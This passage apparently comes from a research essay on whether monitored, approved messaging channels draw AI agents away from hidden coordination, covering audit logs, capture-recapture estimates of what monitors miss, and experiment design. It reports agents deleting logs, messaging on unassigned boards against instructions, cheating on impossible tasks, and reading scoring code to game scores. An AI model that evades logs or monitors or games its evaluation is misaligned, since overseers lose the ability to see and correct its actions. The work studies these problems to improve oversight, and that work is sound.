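Businesses also have reasons to want privacy, since a supplier whose agent announces low stock on a public board tells every competitor as well as the customer. Ordinary web encryption doesn't fully solve this, because it protects a message only on its way to and from the relay. Chapman (2026) notes in *Confidential Agent Messaging*, a draft internet standard, that the companies relaying the message can still read it, and argues that this is not good enough for confidential or personal data. An approved channel that any outsider could read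 would therefore drive away many honest users.

But a message can be private from outsiders without being hidden from the people responsible for the agents. In Reef, for example, software on the sender's computer checks a message for secrets and encrypts it, and the relay passes it on unread. Software on the recipient's computer decrypts the message and checks it for hidden commands. Both computers keep a log in which each entry depends on the one before, so altering an old entry breaks the chain. Microsoft's *AGENTMESH WIRE 1.0* likewise combines encrypted messages with policy checks and an audit log outside the encrypted part.

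An agent with enough access could delete a log on its own computer and write a new one. Reef's signed delivery receipts could help reveal this. If one owner's log contains receipts for messages that are missing from the other owner's log, someone has tampered with a log or bypassed it. An agent could still avoid the whole system by posting on a neglected wiki, as OpenAI's agents did.

Logs that only owners can read also don't help when the owners themselves are responsible for the misconduct. Two sellers could let their agents fix prices and keep the records to themselves. An outside auditor would need the right to inspect the logs, much as a competition authority can demand a company's emails. Chapman proposes messages that carry lasting proof of what each agent asserted, which would let an auditor check one seller's log even if the relay had kept nothing. Inspecting logs this way would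 be narrower than letting the relay read everything, but it would work only if the auditor had reason to suspect those two sellers.

Someone also has to read the logs. AgentDM lets owners on its team plan follow their agents' conversations in Slack, which is easier than opening a log file. An owner who relies on the agent's summaries instead learns only what the agent reports.

### The missing terms

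V, the activity on the visible channel, is the only part of the displacement rate that anyone has measured for Moltbook. *When AI Agents Teach Each Other* reports that the site had 775,620 posts and 12,123,362 comments by about 9 February. Much of this could not have replaced private messages between agents, because 58% of posts in the study's sample were spam for creating cryptocurrency tokens, and an unknown share of the rest came from people posing as agents.

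Nobody knows H0, the number of hidden messages these agents would have exchanged without Moltbook. It was probably small, because most of the agents had no easy way to reach a stranger's agent before they joined. That would have left Moltbook very little to displace, since the displacement rate can't exceed H0 / V. Moltbook is therefore a poor test of what visible channels would do at companies whose agents already use hidden ones.

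H1, the number of hidden messages exchanged while Moltbook was open, is also unknown. The closest available figure is the 4,060 conversations, but Moltbook provided the messaging feature and could read the messages, so they were hidden only from the public and perhaps from some owners. The figure also counts conversations rather than messages and covers only the first few days.

A large increase in hidden messages would barely change the rate. If Moltbook had led agents to exchange 100,000 more messages on private services, d would be about −0.008, which would look like no effect.

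The private services could help measure the change in hidden messages without breaking their encryption, since a relay must have each message's destination and can count what it delivers. Their traffic during the 44 hours when Moltbook was offline would be useful to examine. It should have risen if agents used private services as a substitute for the forum, and fallen if they met on the forum and then moved their conversations elsewhere. ClaudeConnect is the only one of the five services known to have existed by then, so its records, if its creator kept them, may be the only ones that could show which happened.

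## How hidden traffic could be estimated and the question tested

The displacement rate compares hidden activity with and without an approved channel. However, developers can count only the hidden activity they find, and an approved channel may change the share they find. Suppose agents send 100 hidden messages a day and staff catch 60. After an approved channel opens, the agents send 90, but staff are busy reading the new channel and catch only 36. The number caught has fallen by 40%, but the number sent has fallen by only 10%. The error can also go the other way. If posts on the approved channel help staff find hidden sites, the share they catch might rise from 60% to 80%. A fall from 100 hidden messages to 75 would then look like no change, because staff would catch 60 both times.

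### Estimating what two searches missed

Capture-recapture, a method ecologists use to count turtles in a lake, could also estimate hidden traffic among agents. Ecologists catch some turtles, mark them, release them, and later check how many turtles in a second catch have marks. They estimate the total from the overlap between the two catches. Epidemiologists apply the method to lists of patients, and *Capture-Recapture Estimators in Epidemiology* treats each disease surveillance system as one catch. For agents, the two catches could be the hidden traffic found by a program that scans what agents write to shared services and by a team that reads a sample of the agents' reasoning.

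Let n1 be the number of cases the first search finds, n2 the number the second finds, and m the number that both find. Chapman's formula, a version of the method with less bias in small samples, estimates the total as

N = (n1 + 1)(n2 + 1) / (m + 1) − 1

Suppose the first search finds 60 hidden messages and the second finds 50, with 20 in common. Together they have found 90 different messages. The first search found 20 of the second search's 50 messages, or 40%. If it also found 40% of all messages, the total is 60 / 0.4, or 150. Chapman's correction lowers this slightly, to 61 × 51 / 21 − 1, or about 147, so both searches missed roughly 57 messages. The 95% interval for the total is wide, from about 109 to 186.

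The formula assumes that finding a message in one search does not change the chance of finding it in the other. *Mapping and population size estimates of people who inject drugs in Afghanistan* explains that if people included in one count are more likely to appear in another, the estimate is too low, and if they are less likely to, it is too high. With agents, an estimate that is too low seems the greater danger, because two searches will often miss the same messages. If another 100 messages were on a service that neither search covered, n1, n2 and m would not change, and the formula would still give 147 when the true total was 247.

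Conspicuous cases cause a milder form of the same error. *Completeness of hepatitis, brucellosis, syphilis, measles and HIV/AIDS surveillance in Izmir, Turkey* notes that doctors are more likely to report severe cases, which can make reporting look more complete than it is. Messages with stolen passwords may likewise be easier for both the program and the readers to find. A third search helps because it lets researchers model which pairs of searches tend to find the same cases, but it can't reveal messages that all three miss.

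Failing to recognise that two searches found the same case raises the estimate instead. *Quantifying underreporting of law-enforcement-related deaths in United States vital statistics* compared official records with a list that drew on news reports, and 95 of the 1,086 deaths on that list had no match. If searchers had failed to match five of the 20 shared messages, the formula would have given 193 instead of 147. Messages are easier to match than deaths because both searches can save the exact text.

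Both searches must also cover the same period. According to Redwood Research, nearly all the data in its joint investigation with METR came from 7 to 13 July, although OpenAI's agents had used unapproved boards since May. A second search of only May would have no overlap with the first, and the formula would give a total that is far too high.

A developer with only one source of data could adapt the method in *Estimating the size of hidden populations from register data* (Ledberg and Wennberg, 2014), which uses how often each person appears in a single register. If a monitor has flagged most of the agents on its list only once, it has probably missed many others.

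To calculate a displacement rate, a developer would need one estimate with the approved channel and one without. If both were as uncertain as the one above, the developer could not reliably tell a fall of a third from no change. Capture-recapture is therefore more useful for checking how much a monitor misses than for determining whether approved channels work.

### A closed experiment

In a closed test environment, researchers can record everything agents write, so they can count unapproved contact instead of estimating it. They would give every group of agents access to a shared service that the agents can write to but that nobody has offered them for messages, much like Artifactory at OpenAI. They would then assign the groups at random to one of three conditions:

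- no approved channel
- an approved channel, with a notice that staff read it
- the same approved channel, with no information about who reads it

Half of the groups in each condition would get solvable tasks and half impossible ones, which makes six combinations. The groups without an approved channel would supply H0.

The main outcome would be the share of agents that contact another agent through the shared service. Researchers need a strict definition of contact, because agents can read one another's files by accident. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) describes two agents with unrelated tasks that saved their answers under the same name. When one of them later looked up its answer, 52, it found the other's, 77. A note an agent writes for itself shouldn't count either. Researchers could count an agent only if it addresses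 others or uses something another agent left.

They should also record how serious each message is. *Monitorability Disposition in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that models used a self-reporting tool more when they were required to or rewarded for it, but that neither approach worked for medium- and high-severity misbehaviour. An approved channel could also fill up with minor confessions. When given a choice, most models strongly preferred reporting to an AI monitor over a human one, which is another reason to run the earlier suggested trial of varying who reads the channel.

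Agents that aren't told who reads their messages may still assume that someone is watching. *AI Knows When It's Being Watched* (2026) addressed this by including some agents that were told nobody was observing them. Doing the same in this test would sharpen the comparison, but it would mean lying to the agents, since the researchers record everything.

The agents must not have access to the scoring code. Slocum, Palan and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI-HuggingFace*, rebuilt parts of the July incident and measured how often agents asked others for help. Some agents got hold of the scoring code, inferred that asking for help would raise their score, and changed their behaviour accordingly. Slocum and colleagues left those runs out of their results. In a randomised experiment, leaving runs out can bias the comparison if agents in one condition are more likely to look for the code.

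### How close the studies of 2026 have come

Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026) tested the effect of telling agents they were monitored in *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* They gave 420 teams of three agents impossible coding tasks and a team chat, but forbade the agents to discuss their own tasks. They told a random half of the teams that a human auditor reviewed the chat. In those teams, 6.3% of agents broke the rule, compared with 3.2% in the others.

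The researchers had predicted the opposite. Most of the forbidden posts pointed out the faulty test, and 12 of the 68 addressed "the team lead", so the agents may have seen the auditor as someone to report to. This is mildly encouraging for approved channels, because it suggests that agents may still post honest messages when they know someone is reading, even though surveillance seems to have scared off Wikipedia readers. But only 60 of the 1,260 agents posted anything. The chat was also the only place each team could meet, so the experiment can't show whether a watched channel replaces a hidden one.

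Ozer and colleagues also had a scripted teammate post in some of the chats. Cheating rose from 62.9% to 66.2% when the teammate said it had cheated, and fell to 55.7% when it said it had reported the fault. In Vaid's experiment an honest example barely helped, perhaps because those agents also saw a teammate cheat successfully. An approved channel may thus spread honesty as well as cheating, as long as agents don't also see that cheating works.

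*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring unapproved contact. In an offline network of 70 agents, half could not finish because the key they needed had supposedly gone to another agent. When a configuration file listed a message board that nobody had assigned to them, 11 of the 35 stuck agents posted requests for their key. When the file listed a read-only service in its place, none of 70 agents posted, although the board was still running. In another run, the instructions forbade messages to other workers, and 39 of 50 stuck agents posted anyway. That run also had more agents and an added sentence about scoring, so the higher share doesn't mean the ban backfired.

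No agent received its key, because none of the 233 agents that held keys across the runs opened the board. An approved channel could fail in the same way if the agents able to help have no reason to read it. Wang and colleagues did not offer any group an approved alternative, so their results show how readily agents use a board they know about, but not what would draw them away from it.

Abrahamsson and colleagues found that one sentence in the instructions can greatly change how often agents read one another's entries in a shared store. They gave four agents a store that the instructions presented as each agent's own workspace, and gave two of the agents half of a calculation each. Agents running on gpt-6-astra read one another's entries in all 50 runs when told to check the workspace again before submitting, but in only one of 50 without that instruction. A second researcher who built the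 experiment independently got the same result. For another model, the two builds of the experiment gave considerably different results, with agents reading one another's entries in 26 of 49 runs in one and 7 of 28 in the other. Anyone testing approved channels should therefore keep all other instructions identical and have a second team repeat the work.

### Testing whether practice creates the habit

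None of these experiments tests whether practice with an approved channel makes agents seek contact after losing it, as OpenAI suspects happened with its collaboration tool. As a rough substitute for training, Slocum and colleagues added a sentence to the instructions saying that the agent had been trained to collaborate. Agents then asked others for help much more often, but they may have taken the sentence as a hint to collaborate, so the result is weak evidence about training.

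In a proper training arm, researchers would run the test proposed earlier, comparing copies of one model that had practised with the approved channel to copies that had practised without it. Both groups should practise the same tasks for the same time, so that only the channel differs.

Researchers would need several copies of each kind, because two training runs can produce different models by chance, and running more agents on those models would not remove the difference. With three copies of each kind, the three trained with the channel would have a 1 in 20 chance of all ranking above the other three by luck. With five of each, the chance is 1 in 252. Training ten copies of a leading model would be expensive, so researchers might have to use smaller models or a short period of extra training.

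### How many groups it would take

Suppose 10% of agents make unapproved contact without an approved channel, and researchers want to be able to detect a fall to 5%. By the usual standards, they accept a 5% risk of seeing an effect that isn't there and want an 80% chance of detecting a real one. The number of independent runs per condition is then

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.95) / (0.10 − 0.05)² ≈ 430

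Agents in a group are not independent, because one that starts a message board gives all the others somewhere to post. With groups of 50 and a correlation of 0.05 between members of the same group, the number of agents needed grows by a factor of 1 + (50 − 1) × 0.05 = 3.45, to nearly 1,500 agents, or about 30 groups, per condition. All six conditions would take 180 groups and 9,000 agents.

The cost could be modest. Ozer and colleagues paid about $51 in model fees to run 1,260 agents, and at that rate 9,000 would cost about $365. But these agents' tasks were short, with a median of eight turns. Agents that ran for days, as some of OpenAI's did, would cost far more.

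The correlation could also be much higher than 0.05, since boards can attract agents very quickly. At 0.3, researchers would need about 135 groups per condition instead of 30, so they should measure the correlation in a pilot first. Smaller groups would require fewer agents in total, about 630 per condition for groups of ten at a correlation of 0.05, but ten agents may be too few to sustain a board.

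Ignoring the correlation can make a result look much firmer than it is. Wang and colleagues' main comparison is between two groups of 70 agents, and their statistical test treats all 140 as independent, even though the stuck agents all read other agents' posts. With a correlation of only 0.05, a group of 70 provides about as much information as 16 independent agents. Ozer and colleagues avoided this problem by using whole teams as the unit when calculating their margins of error.

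### Which results would favour which view

| Result | What it would favour |
|---|---|
| On impossible tasks, unapproved contact falls with the approved channel, even when agents know that staff read it | The view that approved channels draw activity out of hiding |
| It falls only when agents have no information about readers | A weaker version of that view, because agents avoid a channel they know staff read |
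| It rises with the approved channel | The view that approved channels add to hidden coordination |
| Copies that practised with the channel make more unapproved contact without it | The same view, and isolation during training |
| Unapproved contact is rare on solvable tasks in every condition | Repairing tasks before offering any channel |

A finding of no significant difference would be harder to interpret. An experiment large enough to detect a fall from 10% to 5% could easily miss a fall from 10% to 8%. To conclude that an approved channel only adds to the total, researchers would need a margin of error narrow enough to rule out any fall that a developer would care about.

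These conditions do not fully test isolation, because even the groups without an approved channel can write to the shared service. Researchers could add groups in which each agent has a private copy of the service. The two agents that each had half of a calculation both succeeded in nearly every run before Abrahamsson and colleagues made the stores private, and never both succeeded afterward. Since isolation that works prevents contact by definition, researchers would measure how many agents try to break out and how much useful work the group loses.

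An approved channel may reduce unapproved contact because it lets agents reach staff, not because it lets them reach one another. To check this, some additional groups should get only a reporting tool like the one Gomez tested. If the tool reduced unapproved contact as much as the shared channel did, that would favour keeping agents isolated and giving them a reporting tool.
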